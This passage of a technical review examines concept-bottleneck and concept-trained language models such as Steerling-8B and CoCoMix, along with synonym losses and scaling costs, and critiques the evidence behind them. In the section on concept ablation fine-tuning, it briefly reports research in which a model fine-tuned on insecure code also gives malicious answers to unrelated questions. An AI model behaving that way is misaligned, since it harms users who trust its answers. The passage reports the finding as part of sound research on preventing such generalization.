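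The unlabelled concepts have no labels to substitute, so the software replaces *U* with its training target, *h* − *K**. When it makes both replacements, the two parts add up to *h*, whatever the labels are. At the very start of pretraining it always makes both, so the output layer receives the same hidden state as in an ordinary language model.

The table shows how the settings changed over the two stages.

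| Setting | Pretraining | Mid-training |
|---|---|---|
| Typical share of tokens masked | rises from 20% to 80% | anywhere from 5% to 95% |
| How often labels replace *K* | falls from 100% to 50% | falls from 50% to 0% |
| How often the target replaces *U* | falls from 100% to 50% | 0% |
| Residual dropout | 10% | 30% |
| Known concepts used per token | 16 or all | 32 |
| Unlabelled concepts used per token | all | 128 |
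| Independence loss keeps *K* separate from | *U* | *U* and *R* |

Madsen and colleagues report the number of known concepts in pretraining inconsistently, as the top 16 in one list of settings and all of them in another.

Teacher forcing has to end eventually because a model in use has no labels to rely on, but ending it too early can leave concepts poorly matched to their names. Madsen and colleagues tested this with models of about 1.5 billion parameters, reducing teacher forcing to 50% in one and to zero in the other. Both models predicted text equally well. A language model then rated from 1 to 5 how well the words that each concept promotes match its name. The average was about 3.7 when teacher forcing fell to 50% and 2.6 when it fell to zero. Steerling-8B's rating didn't suffer when teacher forcing fell to zero in mid-training, presumably because its concept embeddings had already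 formed.

Residual dropout randomly removes part of *R*, and its higher rate in mid-training puts more pressure on the concepts to carry the prediction.

The limits of 32 and 128 shorten explanations because each logit is now a sum of at most 160 concept contributions and the residual, instead of more than 130,000 contributions. The limits don't reduce what the output layer receives. If a concept ranks 33rd at some token, the model leaves it out of *K*, and its contribution moves into the residual. A concept with an activation of 0.02 at every token may never reach the top 32, and so contribute nothing through *K*, even with a chunk score of 0.95.

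The other mid-training changes corrected faults that had appeared during pretraining. Scores on some benchmarks had started to fall once about half the text was masked, probably because so little context remained. Madsen and colleagues therefore returned to masking a random share. They added a penalty for correlation between the known concepts and the residual, because nothing else in the mid-training setup would have kept the two separate. They also inserted four short phases of steering practice near the start.

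An instruction-tuned version followed. It used the same dropout and concept limits and no teacher forcing. Madsen and colleagues masked words in both the user's message and the answer so that the model would still treat a mask in the prompt as missing information. In June 2026, Guide Labs opened Clarity, a platform built on Steerling-8B, as an invitation-only research preview.

### The residual undoes the bottleneck

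If we put the definition of the residual back into the sum, the concepts cancel out:

*h*′ = *K* + *U* + (*h* − *K* − *U*) = *h*

Unless someone edits or removes something, the concept layer outputs exactly the hidden state it received. The residual carries whatever the concepts don't capture to the output layer, and this can include information about a named concept. The layer makes attribution exact, but it doesn't force information through the named concepts.

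Many different splits of the same hidden state would be equally exact. If the embedding for "court proceedings" in the worked example were half as long, the known concepts would contribute 1.425 instead of 2.1 and the residual 1.075 instead of 0.4, but the logit would still be 3.7. Neither split is better arithmetically, so the quality of an explanation depends on how well training has divided the hidden state.

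The cancellation also means that setting "court proceedings" to zero lowers the logit by 1.35 only if the residual keeps its old value. If the software recalculated the residual after the edit, the residual's contribution would rise by 1.35 and the logit would not change.

The token loss also doesn't measure whether the concepts are useful, because it depends only on *h* as long as the sum equals *h*. Residual dropout breaks this equality, and teacher forcing can too, depending on how the software calculates the residual when it substitutes the labels. These two techniques may therefore be what connects concepts to words, which would explain why the concepts matched their names less well when teacher forcing fell to zero early.

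Madsen and colleagues warn that if the model relied mostly on the residual, the decomposition would be "algebraically exact but practically vacuous". They use the reconstruction loss and residual dropout to prevent this.

### Why the residual stayed

Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) described an earlier design with no residual in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*. It sent only *K* + *U* to the output layer, so every prediction had to pass through the concepts. They reported only a small loss in performance. Information could still bypass the *named* concepts, because the unlabelled ones could carry anything. By the February 2026 release, the design included the residual as a third path.

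Madsen and colleagues kept the residual because removing it made the model worse. They trained two models of about 1.5 billion parameters, one with a residual and one without. The model without a residual was much worse at predicting held-out text throughout training. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how everyday situations continue, it levelled off at about 31%, while the other model reached 36%. Guessing would give 25%. They also didn't know how this drop in performance would grow in a larger model.

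Compressing the unlabelled embeddings may cause part of the loss. *U* can vary in only 256 directions, so it can't supply everything that the known concepts leave out, and without a residual the rest disappears. In a separate test, the concepts accounted for about 90% of the prediction with a full table of unlabelled embeddings and about 80% with the compressed one. Madsen and colleagues don't report a model with a full table and no residual, which would show whether the residual is needed or just makes up for the compression.

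Removing the residual from the finished model seems to do less harm. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports only a small effect on several benchmarks when the residual is removed at test time. The two results are compatible because Steerling-8B was trained with a residual, and dropout had prepared the model for losing part of it. Multiple-choice tests also only require the model to rank the right answer above a few others, so they don't show whether it could still write fluent text.

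### How much of a prediction has a name

Madsen and colleagues measure the role of the residual by adding up the absolute values of each part's contribution to a logit and calculating what share comes from the concepts. In the worked example, this share is (2.1 + 1.2) / 3.7, or 89%. For Steerling-8B, it averaged 85% after pretraining, 88% after mid-training and 89% after instruction tuning.

This figure can mislead if the parts cancel. If the known concepts contributed 5.0, the unlabelled ones −4.7 and the residual 3.4, the logit would again be 3.7 and the concepts' share would be 74%, although together the concepts would add only 0.3 to the logit.

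It also counts the unlabelled concepts along with the named ones. In the worked example the named concepts supply 57% of the logit, which may be higher than usual. Morishige (2026), an engineer at the IT company Classmethod, ran the released model on the sentence "Python is a popular programming language" and reports in *Can You See What's Inside?* that the named concepts accounted for only 7% to 18% of the contribution at each token, and the unlabelled ones for most of the rest.

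This result comes from one sentence, which Morishige gave to the model with nothing masked. Training applied all four losses only at masked positions, so the shares may be different when the model is generating text. Still, the result is consistent with Guide Labs' figures. If named concepts supply 10% of a prediction and unlabelled ones supply 75%, concepts supply 85% in total, but a reader who knows only the names can follow just 10% of the prediction.

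Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) names the unlabelled concepts after training by listing the tokens that each one promotes most. Some are easy to recognise, such as British spellings, numbers written as words, and "you" in six languages. Most of the unlabelled concepts score between about 0.20 and 0.30 on a coherence measure calculated from the model's representations, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for the known concepts. A language model rated the two groups as about equally crisp, but it based its ratings on their labels and top tokens, which don't show whether a concept is active in the right texts. The names are post-hoc interpretations, much like those of sparse autoencoder features, though unlike those features, the concepts lie on the path to the model's output.

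### What the guarantee covers

A LessWrong post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, suggests that training activations to match labels could make a model look interpretable even if its concepts don't affect its decisions. This isn't quite right at the output layer, where editing a concept changes the logits by a known amount as long as the residual stays fixed.

The objection is stronger for the 32 transformer layers that compute *h* before the concept layer receives it. The model might predict "case" because it has memorised the phrase "dismissed the case", and the concept layer would still attribute part of the logit to "court proceedings". The attribution would be exact, but it would describe the result of the computation and leave out the memorised phrase that produced it.

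Madsen and colleagues call the model inherently interpretable only with respect to particular kinds of attribution, and write that this is "not a global claim about every neuron or attention head". The release announcement goes further and describes a model that can trace any token it generates to the prompt, concepts and training data. To trace an output to training data, the method searches for passages whose representations resemble the output's. Madsen and colleagues state that it doesn't estimate which passages caused the output.

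## Concept objectives that need no concept layer

A developer can also train on concepts without assigning units to them, by changing the loss or the information the model can use during training. The architecture stays standard or nearly so, and nobody has to label a whole corpus, which Madsen and colleagues did for Steerling-8B. Unlike a concept layer, though, these methods mostly don't give people a named number for each concept that they can read and edit.

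### Rewarding any word that fits

Next-token loss counts only one word as correct. If a training sentence reads "this sticker can be placed here", the loss penalises any probability the model gave to "attached" or "put", although both make sense. This can also distort the ranking of concepts. Shani and colleagues point out that "mom" and "mother" split the probability of a single concept, so a less likely concept with only one common name can rank above both.

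Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026), in *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*, use a loss that accepts any word from a set of synonyms. If *S* is the set, including the original word, then

concept loss = −log(sum of *p*(*t*) over all words *t* in *S*)

total loss = (1 − λ) × next-token loss + λ × concept loss

The concept loss applies only to nouns, verbs and adjectives. Other words keep the usual loss.

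Suppose the model gives "placed" a probability of 0.30 and the whole set, including "placed", a total probability of 0.55. The usual loss is −log 0.30, or 1.20, and the concept loss is −log 0.55, or 0.60. With a weight of 0.5 on each, the combined loss is 0.90.

A loss's effect on training depends on how it changes the logits. The table shows the negative gradient of each loss with respect to the logits of each group of words. Training raises a group's logits where the value is positive and lowers them where it is negative.

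| | Usual loss | Equal weights | Concept loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 1.20 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Push on "placed" | +0.70 | +0.47 | +0.25 |
| Push on its synonyms, added up | −0.25 | −0.02 | +0.20 |
| Push on all other words, added up | −0.45 | −0.45 | −0.45 |

With equal weights, the two losses nearly cancel for the synonyms. In general, a synonym with probability *p* gets a push of *p* × (λ/*P* − 1), where *P* is the total probability of the set. Training therefore pushes the synonyms up only while *P* is below λ. In this example, *P* is 0.55, already slightly above the λ of 0.5.

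The concept loss stops penalising the model for spreading probability over the synonyms. Zhang and colleagues write that it encourages the model to do so, but the loss depends only on the total probability, so it is also 0.60 if "placed" has 0.54 and its synonyms share 0.01.

### Where the synonyms come from

Zhang and colleagues draw synonyms from the model being trained. At each content word, they take the model's 100 most likely predictions as candidates and filter them in one of two ways. One filter keeps up to ten candidates that have the same part of speech as the original word and a similar embedding (cosine similarity of at least 0.75). The other uses an instruction-tuned model to identify which candidates could replace the word without changing the meaning of the sentence.

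The embedding filter keeps six to eight synonyms per word on average. The prompting filter keeps about two to seven, depending on the model, and with the smallest Falcon model it finds none for about two-thirds of the words. Neither filter guarantees that the words are interchangeable. "Doctor" and "nurse" may well have similar embeddings, and a set that contains both would teach the model that either word is acceptable.

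Content words also have to be single tokens, which leaves 28% of the tokens in a typical text as possible targets. A concept that takes several words, such as "slippery roads", can't be a target.

### Results on nine models

Zhang and colleagues tested the loss on nine pretrained Llama, Qwen and Falcon models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model once for every combination of two corpora, both filters and four values of λ, for a total of 144 runs. Each run used about 2 million tokens of web text, which is tiny compared with pretraining.

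There were four baselines. The first was the original model, and the second was trained with the usual loss on the same text. The third used random words in place of the synonyms, to test whether any kind of variety in the targets would help. The fourth was trained with the usual loss on extra copies of the text with synonyms swapped in.

The researchers measured how closely the similarity of the models' embeddings for pairs of texts matched people's similarity ratings on nine datasets. They also tested the embeddings on 15 tasks, such as classifying and clustering short texts. The table gives average scores out of 100 over the nine models for one of the corpora and the embedding filter. The last two columns come from a follow-up experiment.

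| Training | Human similarity | Embedding tasks | Human similarity, after contrastive training | Embedding tasks, after contrastive training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4 | 43.7 | 80.1 | 64.9 |
| Usual loss | 50.3 | 44.6 | 79.8 | 64.9 |
| Concept loss, λ = 1 | 51.8 | 46.0 | 79.9 | 65.0 |
| Random words, λ = 0.25 | 47.2 | 42.2 | 79.8 | 64.9 |
| Random words, λ = 1 | 40.3 | 38.5 | 79.9 | 65.1 |

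In the first two columns, the concept loss beats the usual loss by about 1.5 points. The gain is small but appears in all nine models on both measures, ranging from about half a point for the largest Llama model to over four points for the smallest Qwen model. Using random words instead of related ones makes the models worse, so the gain depends on the words being related. The concept loss also does better than training on extra copies of the text with synonyms swapped in.

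On the other corpus, training with the usual loss sometimes made models worse. It lowered the largest Qwen model's similarity score from 41.7 to 30.3, while the concept loss raised it from 41.7 to 43.4.

The Llama models needed very little concept training. Their similarity scores levelled off when only one word in each sequence received the concept loss, and were highest with a quarter of the training data. The loss probably brings out distinctions the models had already learned.

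In the follow-up experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave every model the contrastive training that developers normally use for embeddings. It pulls together the embeddings of texts with related meanings and pushes apart those of contradictory texts. All the scores rose steeply and the differences between models almost disappeared, even for the models trained on random words. Contrastive training is therefore the better way to get good embeddings, and the concept loss adds nothing measurable to it.

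### Questions and perplexity

The concept models did slightly better than all the baselines on three sets of multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge. On three tests of common sense, they did no better than models trained with the usual loss. Zhang and colleagues suggest that synonyms help with facts and vocabulary but give little information about how everyday situations unfold. This explanation is plausible, but no experiment tests it, and the gains on the knowledge questions are small.

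The perplexity results are harder to interpret because overall perplexity was 1 to 2 points higher than with the usual loss, but perplexity on content words was clearly lower. In one set of results for Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity on content words was 25.1 before training, 25.3 after training with the usual loss, and 21.9 after training with λ at 0.5.

Surprisingly, a loss that accepts synonyms makes a model better at predicting the exact word, probably because it gives content words more weight in training. Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation with models trained on the usual loss but with extra weight on content words, chosen to match the concept models in overall perplexity. These models predicted content words even better than the concept models, but matched human similarity judgments less closely. So the improvement in content-word perplexity doesn't require synonyms, but the concept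 models' closer match with human judgments seems to come from them.

### Synonyms and broader terms

*Beyond Tokens* (Iyer, Somani and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method from the same group. It covers only nouns but also uses hypernyms, or broader terms, such as "dessert" and "baked goods" for "cake". The alternatives come either from the dictionary WordNet or from Llama 3 8B, which is given the whole sentence. Context matters because "blizzard" can replace "snow" in Shani and colleagues' holiday example but not before "cones".

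Iyer and colleagues average the log-probabilities of the alternatives, while Zhang and colleagues add up the probabilities before taking the logarithm. The difference looks minor but changes what the model learns. Suppose the 0.55 in the earlier example consists of 0.30 for "placed", 0.15 for "positioned", 0.09 for "attached" and 0.01 for "stuck". The averaged loss is

(1.20 + 1.90 + 2.41 + 4.61) / 4 = 2.53

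Nearly half of this comes from "stuck", the least suitable word. The averaged loss is lowest, at 1.39, when each of the four words has a probability of 0.25. It therefore forces the model to spread its probability and treats rare alternatives as equal to common ones. The summed loss can reach zero however the probability is split among the four words.

The models trained with the averaged loss on hypernyms were much worse at predicting news summaries, with perplexities of 190 and 399, compared with 37 for ordinary training on the same text.

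Iyer and colleagues' other approach, which worked much better, keeps the loss unchanged and adds copies of each sentence with the alternatives swapped in. When they trained on a mixture of news summaries, scientific abstracts and YouTube comments, the model with context-aware hypernyms had lower perplexity than the matching baseline on every test set (34.4 versus 36.2 on news, for example). But the baseline did better when training and test text both came from just one of the three sources. So the paper's general claim that concept-aware models achieve lower perplexity is true of only some of them.

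Iyer and colleagues also report that the concept models were consistently better on seven classification benchmarks after further fine-tuning, but the scores are too erratic to support this. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the same type of concept model scored 82% after earlier training on scientific abstracts and 35%, close to chance, after earlier training on news. With the mixed text, a baseline scored 87.2% and the best concept model 85.5%. There were also 32 concept models and only eight baselines with comparable training, so the concept models had more chances to get a high score by luck.

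The study by Zhang and colleagues is better evidence because it has more models, more suitable controls and more consistent results. Its baseline with swapped synonyms also follows the most successful version of the earlier method.

Neither method gives a person anything new to inspect. The synonym sets are readable, but they exist only in the training data. The finished model has no variable for "fasten to a surface" that someone could read or set to zero. A person can add up the probabilities of "placed", "attached" and "put", but this works equally well with any language model.

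Broader predictions do not show that a model understands the concept. Iyer and colleagues give the example "This word has appeared in 53", for which the ordinary model's top five predictions are all forms of "articles". The concept models also predict "searches", "episodes" and "cases". These words are related but not synonymous, so swapping one for another would change the sentence's meaning.

### Predicting another model's features

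A model trained to predict concepts as well as words produces concepts that people can read. Shani and colleagues proposed such a method in 2023 but did not carry it out. They would insert Wikipedia categories into the training text before the words they describe, such as "frozen desserts" before "ice cream", wherever this made the words easier to predict. The model would then learn to write useful categories itself.

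In *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts*, Tack, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) describe a related method called CoCoMix, which takes its concepts from a sparse autoencoder. They used an existing autoencoder for GPT-2, a small model with 124 million parameters. The autoencoder has 32,768 features, of which 32 are active at each token.

GPT-2 first reads the training text. At each token, a score estimates how strongly each feature influences GPT-2's prediction of the next word, and the four features with the highest scores become the concept labels. The new model has to predict these from its own hidden state, part of the way through its layers. Its loss is

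total loss = next-token loss + 0.1 × concept loss

where the concept loss is the average cross-entropy over the four labels.

The new model also uses its predictions as input to later layers. A small added component compresses the strongest predicted features into one vector and inserts it into the sequence after the token's hidden state, as if it were another token. The later layers also receive the unmodified hidden states, so CoCoMix has a very large side channel through which information can bypass the predicted features.

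Tack and colleagues trained models of three sizes on 20 billion tokens. In the table, distillation means training the new model to match both the text and GPT-2's output probabilities. Accuracy is the average over five multiple-choice tests.

| Parameters | Perplexity: usual loss | Distillation | CoCoMix | Accuracy: usual loss | Distillation | CoCoMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69 million | 25.3 | 25.2 | 24.7 | 42.7% | 42.8% | 42.9% |
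| 386 million | 16.3 | 16.4 | 15.9 | 46.8% | 47.0% | 47.5% |
| 1.38 billion | 14.3 | 14.2 | 13.9 | 48.7% | 49.1% | 49.7% |

The gains are modest, but surprisingly, features from GPT-2 help a model 11 times its size. Distillation helped the larger models less, probably because it also trains them to copy GPT-2's mistakes. CoCoMix can ignore features that don't help, and in the 386-million-parameter model, the weights for about 6% of the features were close to zero.

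Both parts of the method are necessary. In the smallest model, predicting the features without inserting them, or inserting a vector without training it to predict features, reduced perplexity only a little. Predicting GPT-2's entire hidden state instead of selected features gave worse results.

### What the token saving costs

In a longer run on 200 billion tokens, the largest CoCoMix model reached the same perplexity as ordinary training with 21.5% fewer tokens (about 43 billion), though it did not necessarily use less computation.

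The inserted vectors double the number of positions that the later layers process. In the largest model, this affects about 18 of the 24 layers, so the layers together do roughly 1.75 times as much computation per token. Even with 21.5% fewer tokens, total computation would be about a third higher than for ordinary training. This rough estimate ignores several smaller sources of computation, including running GPT-2 over the whole corpus to produce the labels.

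CoCoMix did better than a model that Tack and colleagues trained with "pause tokens", which add the same number of positions but carry no concept labels, so the extra computation does not fully explain its gains. CoCoMix is therefore a reasonable choice when good text is scarcer than computing power.

### Reading and steering the predicted features

After training, a person can see which of the 32,768 features the model predicts at each token and can strengthen or weaken any of them. The features are only numbered, so somebody still has to work out what each one means.

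Tack and colleagues tested steering on a few prompts, including "The best platform for buying tickets is the". The model recommended Ticketmaster.com when they strengthened a feature related to website addresses, and gave a ticket price of $25 when they strengthened one related to money. The same features had similar effects in GPT-2, which suggests that the new model had learned to use them in the same way.

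Other examples are less convincing. With the prompt "Latent concept modeling is a", strengthening the "phone" feature made GPT-2 write about Android devices, but CoCoMix wrote about a relational database. An "aggressive tone" feature produced "I'm not sure what is going on here", which sounds more confused than aggressive. The paper reports no success rate, so these examples show that steering is possible but not how reliable it is.

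CoCoMix also inherits the faults of its autoencoder. If a feature responds to a strange mixture of things, the new model learns to predict that mixture. Selecting labels doesn't help, because it favours features that influence GPT-2's predictions, whether or not a person can understand them.

*Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, which studies models that process images as well as text, suggests that this is a serious problem. Most of the features it examined were hard to interpret, hard to steer with, or both, and concepts users wanted were often missing. It proposes discarding the least useful features and adding a small set of units trained on concepts a person has chosen. Doing the same might give CoCoMix better targets, but it would bring back the need for concept labels.

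### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

Tack and colleagues suggest that developers could make pretraining safer by leaving unsafe concepts out of the targets. This would probably achieve little on its own, because the next-token loss would still reward the model for learning those concepts.

*Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (Casademunt, Juang et al., 2025) introduced a more direct method, which stops the model from using a concept while it learns a new task. Concept ablation fine-tuning addresses cases where the training data fit more than one lesson. For example, researchers have found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may also give malicious answers to unrelated questions. The code examples fit both "write insecure code" and "be malicious", and the loss doesn't distinguish between them.

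The method needs a direction in the hidden state that represents the unwanted concept. Casademunt and colleagues find candidates with a sparse autoencoder or with principal component analysis, which picks out the directions in which a set of hidden states varies most, and then interpret them by looking at the texts that activate them. If *v* is such a direction, with length 1, fine-tuning replaces each hidden state *h* at the chosen layer with

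*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*

If a hidden state has only two numbers, *h* = (3, 1), and *v* = (0.6, 0.8), then *h* · *v* is 2.6, and subtracting 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves *h*′ = (1.44, −1.08). The dot product of *h*′ and *v* is zero, so later layers receive nothing along that direction. A change to the model that only made *h* longer in the direction of *v* would not reduce the loss, so the model has to fit the insecure code in some other way.

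Casademunt and colleagues report that this reduced malicious answers about tenfold without making the model worse at the task it was trained on. The method also worked on two multiple-choice tasks in which the model would otherwise have learned to rely on a misleading cue. It required no changes to the training data, which is useful when a developer can't easily collect examples that rule out the wrong lesson.

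The method requires someone to recognise the unwanted concept beforehand and find the main directions that represent it. Like CB-LLM's linear adversary, it can also miss nonlinear information.

A person can inspect the directions the developer removed, and the texts used to interpret them, to see what the model was kept from using during fine-tuning. The model gains no named variable, but the removed directions can still serve as probes, for instance to check whether the malice direction becomes more active after fine-tuning.

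## Measuring what the concepts cost in capability

Training a model on concepts can make it worse at its main task, because the concept loss competes with the task loss and a concept layer can keep information from reaching the output. Text classifiers usually lose a percentage point or less on broad topics, and Zhang and colleagues found that training on synonym sets raised overall perplexity by 1 to 2 points compared with ordinary training on the same text. The drop in capability is harder to measure in a general language model with a concept layer, and it depends mostly on whether the concepts contain the information needed for the output.

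### Why an incomplete list must cost something

Barbiero and colleagues explain the cost with an inequality from information theory. Let *Y* be the true next word, *Z* the hidden state, *C* the concept activations, and *Ŷ* the best prediction that the output layer can make from *C*. Then

I(*Y*; *Ŷ*) ≤ I(*Y*; *C*) ≤ I(*Y*; *Z*)

where I(*Y*; *Z*) is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing *Z* reduces uncertainty about *Y*. The model computes *C* from *Z*, so *C* can't contain anything about the next word that *Z* lacks.

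If I(*Y*; *C*) equals I(*Y*; *Z*), the concepts are sufficient, and a strict bottleneck can cost nothing. The ten X-ray findings come close to this. If the concepts are incomplete, the lowest loss that any model can reach through them rises by

I(*Y*; *Z*) − I(*Y*; *C*)

Suppose, in the earlier example of a strict bottleneck with the single concept "law", half of the legal passages continue with "case" and half with "charges", and the hidden state distinguishes them perfectly. A model that uses the hidden state can reach a loss of zero on these words, but one that receives only "law" can do no better than give each word a probability of 50%, for a loss of 0.69. More training or a larger transformer would not help, because the bottleneck discards the information after the transformer computes it. Adding a concept for criminal trials might remove the loss completely.

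Even with a complete list of concepts, a model can lose accuracy if its output layer is too simple to use them. Suppose one concept measures temperature, and the word "uncomfortable" is likely when it is very hot or very cold but not in between. A linear output layer can only make the word steadily more likely or steadily less likely as the temperature rises.

Leakage can hide the capability lost to an incomplete concept list. If the "law" activation is 0.90 before "case" and 0.91 before "charges", a sensitive enough output layer can distinguish the two, and the bottleneck appears to cause no loss. A small measured loss is therefore reassuring only if leakage is also low. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron, 2025) proposes two scores for measuring leakage.

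A side channel avoids the loss of accuracy by carrying the missing information around the concepts. Barbiero and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is "an artefact of model design", and propose what they call an isolated residual. If *F*(*c*) is the concepts' contribution to the logits and *r* is the residual's, the two parts train on separate losses:

concept part: loss of *F*(*c*)

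residual: loss of *F*(*c*) + *r*, with *F*(*c*) held fixed

In ordinary joint training, the residual may learn the easy patterns first, leaving little for the concept part to learn. Isolation prevents this. The concept part becomes as good as it would have been if trained alone, and the residual learns only to correct its errors.

Adding a residual is a better design, but an incomplete concept list then reduces interpretability instead of accuracy, because whatever the residual contributes to a prediction has no named explanation. A model with a large enough residual could match an ordinary model without using its concepts.

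Accuracy therefore means little without a measure of how much the model uses its side channel. Debot and Marra distinguish this measure from an existing completeness score, which measures how much information the side channel holds beyond the concepts. If the side channel contains only a scrambled copy of the concepts, the completeness score is perfect, even if every prediction depends on that copy and nobody can interpret it.

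### What a fair comparison needs

The fairest comparison is with a model that has the same backbone and training text but no concept layer or concept losses. Researchers then have to choose between training both models on the same number of tokens and training them with the same amount of computation. A concept model uses more computation per token, so with equal computation it trains on less text. Equal computation is the more useful test for a developer with a fixed budget.

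The concept layer makes up a much smaller share of a large model than of a small one, because the list of concepts stays the same length. The table uses the model sizes and compute formula that Madsen and colleagues give for their design.

| Backbone parameters | Concept layer's share of parameters | Concept layer's share of computation |
|---|---|---|
| 9 million | 89% | 66% |
| 198 million | 38% | 24% |
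| 1.5 billion | 12% | 9% |
| Steerling-8B | 4% | 3% |

With equal computation, the smallest concept model can train on only about a third as many tokens as its twin. At 8 billion parameters, the difference is negligible. Madsen and colleagues expect the concept layer to account for less than 1% of parameters in the largest current models, though a longer list of concepts would raise that figure.

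Their formula leaves out the computation used to label the text. Running a network takes about two operations per parameter per token, so the 600-million-parameter annotator needed roughly 1.8 × 10²¹ operations to label 1.5 trillion tokens, about 2% of the 7.6 × 10²² used to train Steerling-8B. Tagging the initial sample with a 24-billion-parameter model probably added another 1% or 2%. For the smallest model in the table, labelling a token takes nearly three times as much computation as training on it, although developers can reuse the labels for other models.

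### Small models with the same backbone

Barbiero and colleagues trained an ordinary language model and four concept models from scratch, then compared the ordinary model with the other four. All five share a small four-layer backbone in the style of GPT-2 and use a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens. They were trained for 5,000 steps on a corpus based on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The 623 concepts came from a version of the Atlas method.

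| Model | Parameters | Perplexity on held-out text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.21 million | lowest |
| Strict bottleneck | 4.92 million | more than 10 times the ordinary model's |
| Unconstrained residual | 9.78 million | within a small factor of the ordinary model's |
| Steerling-style residual | 6.07 million | within a small factor of the ordinary model's |
| Isolated residual | 6.02 million | lowest of the four concept models |

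A tenfold increase in perplexity adds 2.3 to the loss per token, more than three times the loss in the "case" and "charges" example. Even for simple stories, 623 concepts are far from enough to predict the next word.

The isolated residual recovered most of this loss. When Barbiero and colleagues switched it off, perplexity returned to about the level of the strict bottleneck, so most of the model's ability to predict words depends on the residual.

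The results support a weaker claim than the one in the paper's abstract, which is that interpretable models match ordinary ones "without making any compromise on interpretability". Language models can differ greatly even when their perplexities differ by a small factor. In the CoCoMix experiments, more than tripling an ordinary model's size, from 386 million to 1.38 billion parameters, reduced perplexity by a factor of only 1.14. The concept models also had 17% to 132% more parameters than the ordinary one, which should have helped them.

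### Removing the residual from a larger model

Madsen and colleagues provide the most direct evidence from a general language model. They trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models, one with a residual and one without. On HellaSwag, removing the residual eliminated nearly half of the model's advantage over chance. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, the model without a residual tended to assign lower probabilities to the correct answers in the second half of training.

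This experiment probably understates how much capability a model would lose by using only named concepts, because the model without a residual still had its unlabelled concepts. However, compressing the embeddings of those concepts may account for part of the loss.

Other changes to the concept layer, such as compressing the unlabelled embeddings, made little or no difference to benchmark scores as long as the residual remained. This is expected, because the residual restores the original hidden state.

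The same point limits what we can learn from their larger scaling experiment, in which every concept model kept its residual. The experiment measures how much the concept losses, the residual dropout and the extra computation reduce the transformer's performance, but not how much performance is lost by making predictions depend on concepts.

### The scaling sweep

Madsen and colleagues trained four families of models: left-to-right models and diffusion models, each with and without concepts. All used the same data and optimiser settings, with backbones from 9 million to 5.7 billion parameters. For each family, the researchers chose four budgets of computation and trained four to six sizes of model at each budget, giving the smaller models more tokens. They then estimated the lowest loss that each budget could achieve and fitted the four results to

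lowest loss = *a* × *C*^α

where *C* is the computation. An exponent α of −0.060 means that ten times the computation lowers the loss by about 13%, and −0.070 means that it lowers it by about 15%.

A second fit estimates the loss floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data:

loss = floor + *A*/*P*^*p* + *B*/*D*^*q*

Here *P* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the fit determines the other values. The table gives 90% intervals in brackets.

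| Family | Computation budgets | Exponent α | Loss floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 6 × 10¹⁸ to 1 × 10²⁰ | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Left-to-right with concepts | 1 × 10¹⁹ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | 6 × 10¹⁸ to 1 × 10²⁰ | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | 1 × 10¹⁹ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

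When Madsen and colleagues announced these results in June 2026, they wrote that the concept models improve at the same rate as ordinary ones, but their loss stays higher by a small, constant amount.

The fitted exponents differ within each pair, and their intervals don't overlap, so they don't support a constant gap in loss. The technical report instead claims that concepts shift the *exponents* by a small fixed amount for each type of backbone. When the exponents differ, the gap changes with compute. The concept models improved faster, so the gap should have narrowed over the range of the experiment.

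Madsen and colleagues attribute the faster improvement to the concept layer's size. They argue that it takes up so much of the smallest models that their losses start unusually high, and that this handicap fades as the backbone grows. The explanation is plausible and fits the change in the best model size. With ten times the computation, the best size grew 3.4-fold in the ordinary left-to-right family (exponent 0.528, interval 0.503 to 0.551) and 4.2-fold in the one with concepts (exponent 0.621, interval 0.580 to 0.698). In the diffusion families, the exponent rose from 0.632 to 0.686. But if the slopes mostly reflect a handicap that disappears in larger models, they are of little use for estimating the gap between large models.

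The range of budgets is also narrower than the "three orders of magnitude" that Madsen and colleagues describe. The largest budget is about 50 times the smallest, or 17 or 31 times within a single family. The researchers gave the concept models higher budgets because their estimates were unreliable at the lowest one. The two kinds of model can be compared directly at two shared budgets and a third that is nearly the same, but the technical report shows the gap in loss only on a graph.

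The loss floors are a further reason for caution. The experiment was probably too small to locate them, as the wide intervals suggest. A floor should mainly reflect how unpredictable the text is, which a concept layer doesn't change, yet in both pairs the estimated floor was about 0.7 lower with concepts. If those estimates were right, concept models would eventually become much better than ordinary ones. For diffusion models, the estimate also depends on how researchers calculate the loss, and four methods gave floors between 1.9 and 3.4 for the same ordinary models.

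The second fit predicted Steerling-8B's loss fairly well, even though the model used about 250 times as much computation as the largest budget in the experiment. The fit forecast a loss of 2.61 and the actual loss was 2.72, which corresponds to about 12% higher perplexity than expected. Extending the simple power law would have given 2.25. This shows that the loss of a concept model can be forecast, but finding out whether the gap stays small at that size would require an ordinary model for comparison.

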